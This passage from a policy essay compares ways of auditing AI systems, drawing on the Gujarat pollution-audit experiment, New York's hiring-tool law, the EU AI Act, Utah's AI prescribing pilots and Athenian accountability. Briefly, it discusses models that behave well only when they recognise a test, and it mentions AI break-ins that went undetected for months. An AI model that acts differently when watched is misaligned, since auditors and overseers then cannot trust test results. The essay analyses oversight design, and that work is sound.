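Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai is right about this gap, although her company would profit from rules that favour accredited auditors.

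In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would protect audit firms that do the work properly from cheaper, less careful competitors. An AI company that wants only a favourable report has no reason to pay extra for a thorough one.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors chosen by their clients comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants that could pollute heavily had to send the state regulator a yearly audit by a private firm, and each plant picked and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested another arrangement over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

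They worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. The other plants carried on as before.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a fee it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | Few | A second team repeated a random sample of the readings |
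| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay linked to accuracy in the second year |

The existing system was close to useless. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from their chimneys), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, as they would if the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass.

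Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from finding more honest people.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a plant from the median to the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off.

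The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. Two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find new ways of colluding, such as side payments. But the effects were large, and in 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

More checking does not always help much. In a second experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the regulator's own inspections at randomly selected plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They concluded that the extra inspections were poorly targeted, since the regulator's staff were already using their judgement to find the worst polluters. Together, the two results support choosing auditors at random but leaving them free to look for particular faults they suspect.

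### Would the same reform work for AI?

Suppose an auditing firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from an AI company and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the contract by 60 percentage points, an honest bad report costs the firm $2.4 million on average. If repeat checks expose one false report in five, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $12 million for honesty to be more profitable. If someone other than the AI company assigns and pays the auditor, the firm loses no business by reporting honestly, and a much smaller penalty is enough. The Athenians assigned judges by lot on the morning of a trial for a similar reason.

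But Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and the Accord has only six companies. If those six controlled the pool of money, an auditor might avoid offending any of them, so someone else would have to set the fee and run the draw. A government could do it, though officials might send a friendly auditor to a favoured company and a hostile one to a critic. Drawing auditors in public from a list fixed in advance would make that harder.

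The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut down a plant. Under the Accord, an accurate report would go to a board committee, whose members might prefer not to delay a profitable release. The experiment gives no reason to expect that truthful reports would change much without an outside body able to act on them.

AI behaviour is also harder to measure than smoke, since a model may detect that it is being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's training records and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) does not solve this. In Gujarat, a second team could expose a lying auditor by repeating the measurement. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a second team will probably get the same misleadingly good result as the first.

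### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has required outside audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

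The main calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.70. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and can keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes this as procedural compliance, with remedies left to other mechanisms.

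For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by deciding that its managers do not rely much on the tool.

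Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the law for *Auditing Work*. Auditors said they struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools. Interviewees disagreed about who counted as a proper auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had not established an effective system of audits, and blamed lobbying for its narrow definition of the tools it covers.

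The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city enforced the law. His office's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department had received only two complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. They also placed test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

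The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost an employer more than $500,000. But the city relied mainly on complaints to find violators, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved, whereas an Athenian with a grievance against a market inspector usually knew who had wronged him.

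The comptroller's review checked the city department's work, as the second team had checked the auditors' work in Gujarat. It repeated the department's check on the same companies and showed that the original inspectors had missed most of the likely violations. The review came more than two years after enforcement began, and nobody had scheduled it when the law took effect.

### The EU's checks before and after sale

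The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines assessment before sale with monitoring afterwards. Its strictest rules for AI products cover "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets credit. Before selling one, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

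| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education or credit | The developer |
| Face recognition and other biometric systems | The developer, if it has fully applied approved European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing rules, often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation that a national government has approved to certify products. The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. But for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's own list, no outsider assesses the system before sale.

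Medical devices show how certification can fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV's inspectors announced their visits, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. A new EU regulation that year required unannounced inspections. An auditor who only reads an AI company's safety procedures relies on what the company chooses to show, much as TÜV's inspectors did.

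After a high-risk AI system is sold, its developer must collect and analyse data on how it performs, and the deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The developer must normally report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died. National authorities can demand documents, test systems and order companies to withdraw them. A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

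The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest break-in. A company that searches its records poorly can meet the deadline and still report long after the incident. Regulators should ask how a company searches its records as well as how quickly it reports.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Parliament and the member states then agreed to postpone the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but until then employers can buy hiring tools that have never been through the assessment.

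Separate rules in the Act have applied to general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they should normally use independent outside evaluators. One exception is for developers that have searched for qualified evaluators and found none, so a reluctant developer has little reason to search hard.

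### Proposals for independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now leads AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits but does not sell them. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access to inside information. At the highest, they check continuously and have enough access to detect a company that is trying to deceive them. The paper
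 treats the upper levels as goals for the future.

These grades would make reports easier to interpret. METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 and its October review of internal evidence at Anthropic were very different exercises, but a company could describe either as an outside assessment. The grades would not remove the conflict of interest if companies still choose their auditors, because a company could look for a lenient one at any level.

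A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain some protection in court if its model later harmed someone. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it makes a weak certificate more dangerous than none. An injured person could lose a claim because of a careless audit. A lenient certifier would probably attract the most customers, unless the state checked its work as closely as the second team checked readings in Gujarat.

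*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes opening the process to people the company did not hire. Outside researchers would report flaws in a standard format, with legal protection if they tested in good faith. The reports would go to every developer whose models might share the flaw. This resembles the second stage of the Athenian final audit, when anyone could bring a complaint to the examiners. The proposal would help with faults that users can trigger, but an outsider could not have found Anthropic's break-ins without the company's records.

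The need for secrecy is a serious objection to any deep audit. Kun notes that disclosure can conflict with safety, privacy and intellectual property. Random assignment could make this worse, because an auditor who moves from one AI company to a rival would know the first company's methods. Confidentiality agreements and long gaps between assignments would reduce the risk. To keep technical details private, the auditor could send the full report to a public authority and tell the public only what the audit had examined, what the company had refused to show and which problems remained.

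Expertise is scarce too. Desai argues that an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Many of the best technical evaluators work for AI developers, used to, or hope to. If only three firms are competent and two are ineligible because they have advised the company under audit, a random draw can only select the third. Mixed teams and publicly funded training for auditors would help.

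A public regulator could do the auditing itself. Rost gives his highest rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, collects reports of harm afterwards and can order recalls. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Most were narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI, so the agency's record may not show how well a regulator would oversee general-purpose agents.

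The cost of a good audit matters more for small developers than for the six signatories, which can easily afford one. Desai wants requirements to match the risk, since an expensive process would exclude smaller firms. A sensible rule would depend on what a system can do and what authority it has. A small company's agent that makes payments may need a closer audit than a large company's tool for summarising meetings.

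Customers could demand audits even if no law required them. Kun gives the example of networking equipment, whose makers send their products to a laboratory for testing because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that worked with only some devices. Although the makers fund the laboratory, they would gain little from a lenient test, since buyers would soon discover the fault. But a buyer may use an AI agent for months without seeing a rare, dangerous failure, so a lenient audit could go unnoticed much longer.

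Audits also go out of date quickly, and an annual one could easily describe a model the company has already replaced. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the certification company AIUC now offer a combined audit of a company's controls and its AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Even then, an agent could run on a new model for nearly three months before anyone retested it, unless the contract required a test whenever the model changed.

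## Checks during the term: Pericles' removal and Utah's AI prescriber

Most outside audits look back at work an AI system has already done. The Athenians could also act against an official during his term. In 430 BC they did this to Pericles, who had led them into war with Sparta the year before.

### Pericles loses his command and gets it back

Pericles had persuaded the country people to abandon their farms, shelter behind the city walls and leave the fighting to the fleet. In the summer of 430 the Spartans ravaged Attica for the second year running, and an epidemic spread through the crowded city. Pericles sailed against Epidaurus, a town in the Peloponnese, with 100 Athenian ships and failed to take it. The Athenians sent envoys to Sparta to seek peace, failed to get it, and turned against Pericles.

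In Thucydides' account, the Athenians accepted Pericles' policy after he spoke to the Assembly. They stopped approaching Sparta and put more effort into the war. But they were still angry about their losses, since the poor had lost the little they owned and the rich their fine country houses, and they stayed angry until they had fined him. Not long afterwards they elected him general again, because their own losses hurt less by then and they thought him the best man for the city's needs.

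Thucydides doesn't give the charge or the size of the fine, or mention that Pericles lost his command. Plutarch reports the loss of command, and his sources gave fines of between 15 and 50 talents and three different names for the prosecutor. Diodorus puts the fine at 80 talents, and Plato writes that the Athenians convicted Pericles of theft and nearly sentenced him to death. None of these writers names the procedure. Historians infer a confidence vote followed by a trial, partly from the rules that Aristotle recorded about a century later.

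The Athenians elected their generals in the spring, so Pericles was probably back in office by the summer of 429. He died that autumn.

### A vote that needed no proof

A final audit alone would have left Pericles in command until his year ran out. In a confidence vote, Athenians could take the fleet away from a general before his next expedition without having to show that he had broken a law. That mattered because an honest general can still lose ships through bad judgement, and auditors looking for theft or bribery would find nothing wrong with his accounts.

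The Athenians could also reverse a removal, unlike an execution. Pericles was fined and spent several months out of office before they returned him to it. His son, also named Pericles, was one of the six generals they executed after the battle of Arginusae, and they could not undo this when they later changed their minds.

But the vote of 430 looks more like anger than a judgement on the evidence. If the Athenians had decided that the strategy was wrong, they would presumably have dropped it, but they kept it and fined Pericles, who had proposed it. He deserved some blame, since his plan had packed the city with refugees, who lived in stifling huts and died in great numbers. Still, nobody had foreseen an epidemic, and the Assembly had voted for the war.

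Frequent votes make this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose a competent general has a 2% chance of losing any one vote because the news is bad. Over ten votes in a year, his chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If a court then acquits four out of five such generals, the chance of a wrongful dismissal falls to about 4%. But the trial only helps if the judges are calmer than the voters, and in 430 both came from the same frightened city.

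A company or a government can reasonably suspend an AI agent on weaker evidence than this, because the agent suffers no disgrace and someone else can usually do its work for a while. A change of mood should not be enough reason to turn it back on.

### Utah's acne prescriber

On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began using an AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah without a visit to a doctor. The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for twelve months, as long as Nolla keeps to the proposal it submitted. The office, the state's licensing division and Nolla signed it.

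Patients pay $4.99, give their medical history and upload photos of their faces in different lighting. The AI analyses the photos, recommends a treatment and follows up weekly, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The AI gains authority in stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that two physicians must approve each one independently. In the next stage, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them all afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), says this stage ends at the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it would cover roughly 500 patients after the first 100.

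Accounts of the last stage also differ. Becker's describes a weekly sample, but the state puts the weekly reviews in the middle stage and says physicians then check at least 10% of cases each month.

To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", a reason to refuse treatment or pass the patient to a human. Hard stops include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. The company can propose such benchmarks, but the state must approve them.

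### How much 500 patients can prove

If each patient counts as one decision and the reviewers miss nothing, then, as in testing before release, an AI with error rate *p* handles *n* cases without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest error rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence.

| Cases reviewed without an error | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of missing an error that strikes once in 1,000 cases |
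|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% | 90% |
| 250 | Above about 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | Above about 0.24% | 29% |

A perfect record over 500 patients is therefore good evidence against frequent mistakes by the AI, but not against rare ones. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases will probably not appear until physicians no longer read every prescription.

The 95% benchmark reasonably allows for some disagreement, since physicians disagree with each other about acne creams. But it is also fairly easy to pass by luck. An AI that the physicians would overrule in 7% of cases has a 29% chance of meeting the benchmark over 100 patients. In its guidance, the state asks for consistent agreement over "hundreds of cases", which would make a lucky pass less likely.

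Hard stops are harder to test than the total number of patients suggests. If three patients in 100 have a reason to be refused, 500 patients include only about 15 of them. Even if the AI caught all 15, it could still be missing up to 18% of such patients. Testers could narrow that estimate much faster with invented patients. If the AI correctly refused all 300 in a test, each with a different reason for refusal, it would probably miss no more than about 1% of similar real patients. The state says independent firms will stress-test the system's safeguards, and they could be most useful running tests like this.

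Fadul said that Nolla had tried the AI on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, but he did not tell KSL how many it got wrong. Zero errors in that many cases would rule out an error rate above about 0.03%, provided that the cases resembled Utah's patients and that somebody knew the right answers.

### What a sample adds

If Nolla later treats 200 new patients a week and physicians check 20 of them at random, an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would affect about ten patients a year. The physicians would read 1,040 prescriptions that year and have a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. The sample therefore slowly adds to the evidence from the earlier stages about rare, steady faults.

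Sampling works much better when something suddenly goes wrong. If the AI starts making a mistake with one patient in 20, the physicians have a 64% chance of seeing it in the first week's sample of 20 cases and a 95% chance within three weeks. By then about 30 patients will have received a wrong prescription. If the physicians instead read four weeks of samples at once, they will almost certainly notice the mistake, but about 40 patients may already be affected.

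Besides sampling, the state requires Nolla to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then has to stop prescribing by itself, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Like the Athenian vote, this rule suspends first and investigates afterwards, but a specified event triggers it rather than the public's mood. Its weakness is that Nolla has to find out about the harm, and a patient whose rash gets worse may throw the cream away without reporting it.

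### What an update does to the count

These calculations assume that the same AI made all 500 decisions. If Nolla changes the model after patient 400 and reaches patient 500 without an error, the new version has made only 100 error-free decisions. That rules out an error rate above 3%, rather than 0.6%. A new version that gets one case in 50 wrong would have a 13% chance of making no errors in those 100 cases.

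Nolla needs the state's written consent to change the proposal it works under. The state should treat a new model as such a change, even if the drugs and the questions stay the same.

Restarting full review after every update would be safest, but it would discourage Nolla from fixing known faults. The company could instead run the saved cases through the new version and give physicians only those where the recommendation changed. If 12 of 500 changed, two physicians could read them in a morning. The new version would then need a shorter period of full review, mainly to catch problems with patients unlike any in the saved cases.

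### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use an AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has signatures from October 2025, and the service opened the following January. The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle, and the AI checks it against a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI cannot start a treatment or change a dose.

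| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New prescriptions for acne | Renewals for long-term conditions |
| Medicines | A few skin treatments | About 190 |
| Review before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to about patient 500 or 600 | Next 1,000 |
| Later sample | At least 10% a month, by the state's account | 5–10% a month |

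Doctronic's original agreement required 250 patients in total across all medicines. The AI could have qualified to work unsupervised almost entirely by renewing blood pressure pills, and then renewed blood thinners without supervision. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250. This is an improvement because the evidence now has to come from the kind of decision the AI will be making. The agreement also allows for regular updates to the system, but its three review phases do not restart after an update.

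The results so far are limited. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises figures that Doctronic gave the state and that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250.

In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. That is more than 2% if they reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, or about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. Either rate is too high for unsupervised work with medicines that can cause serious harm, unless most of the 13 concerns were minor. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah presentation to the medical licensing board, describes the disagreements as generally mild and the system as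 overcautious. It also reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but gives no figures.

Doctronic says that its AI agrees with physicians 97% of the time and that no patient has come to harm. As long as physicians approve renewals before they go out, a lack of harm reflects their work as well as the AI's, so it is weak evidence about the AI alone. Evandros' accuser would have made the same objection to a man whose colleagues had kept him out of trouble.

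Reviewers can also miss the same problems as the AI. Some medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to test results, and warned that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If the reviewing physicians have only the patient's answers to go on, they may wrongly agree with the AI.

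### The medical board objects

Utah's medical licensing board had no vote on the Doctronic pilot. Its chairman told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned about it from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Eleven of the 14 members then asked the state to suspend the pilot.

The state refused the board's request within a day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that physicians were still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They also told the board it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

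Their main argument was sound for the first stage, because the AI did not yet have the independence that worried the board. But it did not address whether the list of medicines was safe for the later stages. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, so at least part of the list needed review. The board now also has a working group that reviews proposals.

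Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Physicians stand to lose work to cheap automated renewals. The state office that supervises the pilots is also supposed to foster innovation, and a failed pilot would reflect badly on its decision to approve it. The office can end either pilot, and it may cancel Doctronic's at any time and for any reason, so it has as much discretion as the Assembly had in 430. But the Assembly had to hold its vote ten times a year, while Utah's office receives monthly reports and need not decide anything until a pilot's term runs out. Doctronic's first year ended in October, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open in November, so the office has presumably extended it.

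### Limiting what an official can do

Votes and samples work only when somebody notices a problem. Athens also limited the damage from unnoticed problems by keeping terms short and dividing most jobs among ten men.

Aristotle traces the short term to the city's early history, when the chief officials ruled first for life, then for ten years and finally for one. The one-year limit did not stop Damasias, who was elected archon in the early sixth century and stayed for two years and two months, until the Athenians drove him out by force. Rival classes then compromised by agreeing to share the office among ten archons for the following year.

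Utah has an advantage over the Athenians who had to expel Damasias. When a pilot ends, the ordinary law on prescribing applies again and the company has no right to continue, even if nobody has proved that the AI did anything wrong.

The generals were the main exception to Athens' limits on officials. Pericles had won re-election for well over a decade, and he dominated the city's policy despite having nine colleagues. A vote during the term therefore mattered more for a general than for a market inspector, whose job would end within the year whatever he did.

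A short drug list protects patients in a similar way. The expected harm from an AI prescriber is its error rate multiplied by the number of patients and by the damage a typical error does. Reviewing 500 cases puts a bound only on the error rate. If the true rate is 0.6% and the AI treats 10,000 people, it will make about 60 errors. With Nolla's list, which excludes pills, hormones and the powerful acne drug isotretinoin, most of those 60 patients would end up with sore skin or acne that doesn't improve. With the blood thinner apixaban, which is on Doctronic's list, some of them could have a stroke or a serious bleed. So 500 cases without an error can justify letting Nolla's AI prescribe independently but not Doctronic's.

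The drawback of narrow authority is that patients who need anything else must still wait for a doctor, and Utah began these pilots partly because it has too few doctors. There is also steady pressure to widen that authority. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. Either change should start a new count, because choosing the right acne cream 500 times doesn't show that an AI can recognise a woman for whom the contraceptive pill might cause a blood clot.

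## When to check before and when to check after

Utah's officials had to decide how many of an AI's prescriptions physicians should read before the AI worked alone, and how many they should read afterwards. Economists have studied a similar choice for factories, medicines and other hazards. A government can make companies follow safety rules before anyone gets hurt, or let them choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm they cause.

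### Four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that decide which method works better.

| Condition | Favours rules beforehand | Favours liability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The authorities know more than the company | The company knows more than the authorities |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed what the company owns | The company could pay in full |
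| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | High | Low |
| Administrative cost | Checking everyone is cheap | Harm is rare, so few cases reach a court |

Shavell suggested that governments' choices broadly fit these conditions. For example, they mostly control serious hazards to health and the environment through rules set in advance. A polluter may be unable to pay for all the illness it causes, and people who fall ill years later may never find out who was responsible.

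For AI agents, the conditions conflict. A developer usually knows far more about its model than any government does, which favours liability. But people often cannot tell that an agent has harmed them, which favours checking beforehand. The first two organisations that Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins had not noticed them, so they could hardly have sued. Administrative cost also favours checking beforehand, since one set of tests can cover thousands of copies of a model.

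Courts can raise damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape. If a wrongdoer has a probability *q* of having to pay for a harm *h*, damages of *h*/*q* make his expected payment equal to the harm (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). Athens' tenfold penalty for theft had a similar effect. But higher damages are also more likely to exceed what a wrongdoer can pay. The old law that reserved the treasurership of Athena for the richest class may have helped, because a rich man had more property to lose. Once the Athenians stopped enforcing it, a poor treasurer could steal far more than he could repay.

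The final audit differed from liability in Shavell's sense. A lawsuit needs a victim who knows he has been wronged, but an Athenian official had to submit his accounts even if nobody complained. The city could therefore catch thefts that no single citizen would have noticed, though it had to audit many honest men to do so.

### Why both together can work better

In another paper that year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that neither method is always better and that using both is generally best. A regulator with limited information has to set one rule for all companies, which is too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability is too weak when companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. If a government uses both, the rule sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the most dangerous companies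 to do more.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson gave another reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), which applies even to a rich company that is certain to be sued. Under the usual rule of negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, but it has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

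Suppose, as an invented example, that a company can test an agent for one, two or three months, at $1 million a month. The expected harm afterwards is $4.8 million with one month of testing, $3.5 million with two and $3.0 million with three. Two months is best for society because it gives the lowest combined cost of testing and harm. The percentages below are the company's estimates of the chance that a court would find its testing inadequate and make it pay for the harm.

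| Months of testing | Testing plus expected harm | Company's expected cost, court fairly predictable | Company's expected cost, court unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.8m | $5.56m (95%) | $3.64m (55%) |
| 2 | $5.5m | $3.75m (50%) | $3.75m (50%) |
| 3 | $6.0m | $3.15m (5%) | $4.35m (45%) |

Another month of testing reduces both the harm and the risk that the company will have to pay for it. If the court is fairly predictable, a third month almost removes that risk, so the company tests for too long. If the court is unpredictable, extra testing hardly changes the risk, and the company stops after one month.

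A legal minimum can correct the second mistake. Suppose the law now requires one month of testing, and the company concludes that a court would always expect more. The company would then consider liability certain after one month of testing and 91% likely after two, up from 50%. Two months would cost it about $5.2 million, compared with $5.8 million for one month and $5.5 million for three. The company would therefore test for two months, which is the right amount, even though the law requires only one.

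Kolstad and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general. When companies also face liability, the legal minimum should normally be lower than the ideal level of care, and should equal it only if there is no chance of a court judgment. If companies are already too cautious, a minimum makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed an additional, mild assumption.

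In a 1987 working version, Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology too new for anyone to predict what a court would demand, and car accidents as an example of the opposite. AI agents are probably closer to genetic engineering, which is an argument for a modest legal minimum. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds that combining the two methods may also be best when money cannot fully compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury.

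### Choosing good officials or deterring bad ones

These theories treat a check as a way to make people more careful. A check can also help voters or employers decide whom to keep. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, the political scientist James Fearon (1999) separated punishing bad performance from selecting good people. He calls A accountable to B if A is supposed to act on B's behalf and B can punish or reward A for how A does it.

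The scrutiny before office could only help select officials, since a candidate had not yet done anything in the post. A treasurer's final audit mainly served to deter misconduct. He could not hold the same post again, so the audit had no bearing on reappointment. Generals could serve repeatedly, so the Athenians could use what they learned about a general at the next election.

The two purposes can conflict. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, show that when voters give politicians stronger incentives to work, they may find it harder to learn which politicians are good. If one official in five is dishonest and half of the dishonest ones steal in their first year, a clean first year lowers the chance that an official is dishonest from 20% to 11%. If fear of the audit means that only 5% of the dishonest ones steal, a clean year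 lowers that chance only to 19%. The city loses less money that year but learns almost nothing about whom to trust with a bigger job. Evandros' accuser made a similar point about good behaviour under the democracy.

Selection can still work when deterrence fails. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who can replace a politician after seeing how he performs. Some politicians always make an effort, while others are opportunists who may not. When voters can never fully discipline the opportunists, selection matters more than incentives. This is encouraging for overseeing AI agents, because a deployer can use an audit to find and replace a bad agent even if the agent doesn't care about being audited.

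### What each check costs

In another invented example, a company is about to deploy AI agents for a year. Five per cent of them are unfit, and each unfit agent does $100,000 of harm a month. A fit agent is worth $200,000 over the year. The company can screen the agents beforehand, but the screen catches only 60% of the unfit ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the fit ones. It can instead audit them all at the end of the year, or check them at the end of every month with a test that catches half of the unfit agents still at work.

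| Check | Expected cost per agent: $100,000 of harm a month | Expected cost per agent: one $5 million loss in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Screen beforehand | $43,000 | $119,000 |
| Audit at the end of the year | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| Check every month | About $10,000 | $250,000 |

With the screen, 2% of all agents are unfit but still pass. Each does $1.2 million of harm over the year, which averages $24,000 across all agents. The screen also rejects some fit agents, which adds an average cost of $19,000. Without the screen, every unfit agent works for twelve months before the year-end audit, at an average cost of $60,000 across all agents. With the monthly check, an unfit agent works for about two months on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) and does $200,000 of harm. Since 5% of agents are unfit, the average cost across all agents is $10,000.

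The last column replaces the monthly harm with a single irreversible loss of $5 million, which every unfit agent causes in its first month. The screen still prevents 60% of the harm. Both later checks happen after the loss and prevent none of it, so the method that was cheapest in the first case is now one of the two most expensive.

The reversal depends on when the loss occurs as well as whether it is permanent. If the $5 million loss were equally likely to fall in any month of the year, the monthly check would catch most unfit agents before the loss occurred. The expected cost would be about $42,000, compared with $119,000 for the screen, even though the money would still be unrecoverable. Using both would lower the expected cost to about $36,000.

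More checking is not always better, though. In the steady-harm case, adding the screen to the monthly check raises the cost from $10,000 to $23,000, because the value lost by rejecting fit agents exceeds the harm the screen prevents. If every unfit agent causes its $5 million loss in the first month, adding a monthly check to the screen achieves nothing.

These figures favour the monthly check because they leave out the cost of carrying it out and assume that it never wrongly withdraws a fit agent. If each check wrongly withdrew 2% of the fit agents for the rest of the year, the company would lose nearly $20,000 more per agent, for a total of about $30,000. The monthly check would still be better than the screen unless each check also cost more than about $1,100 per agent.

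### Many copies of one agent

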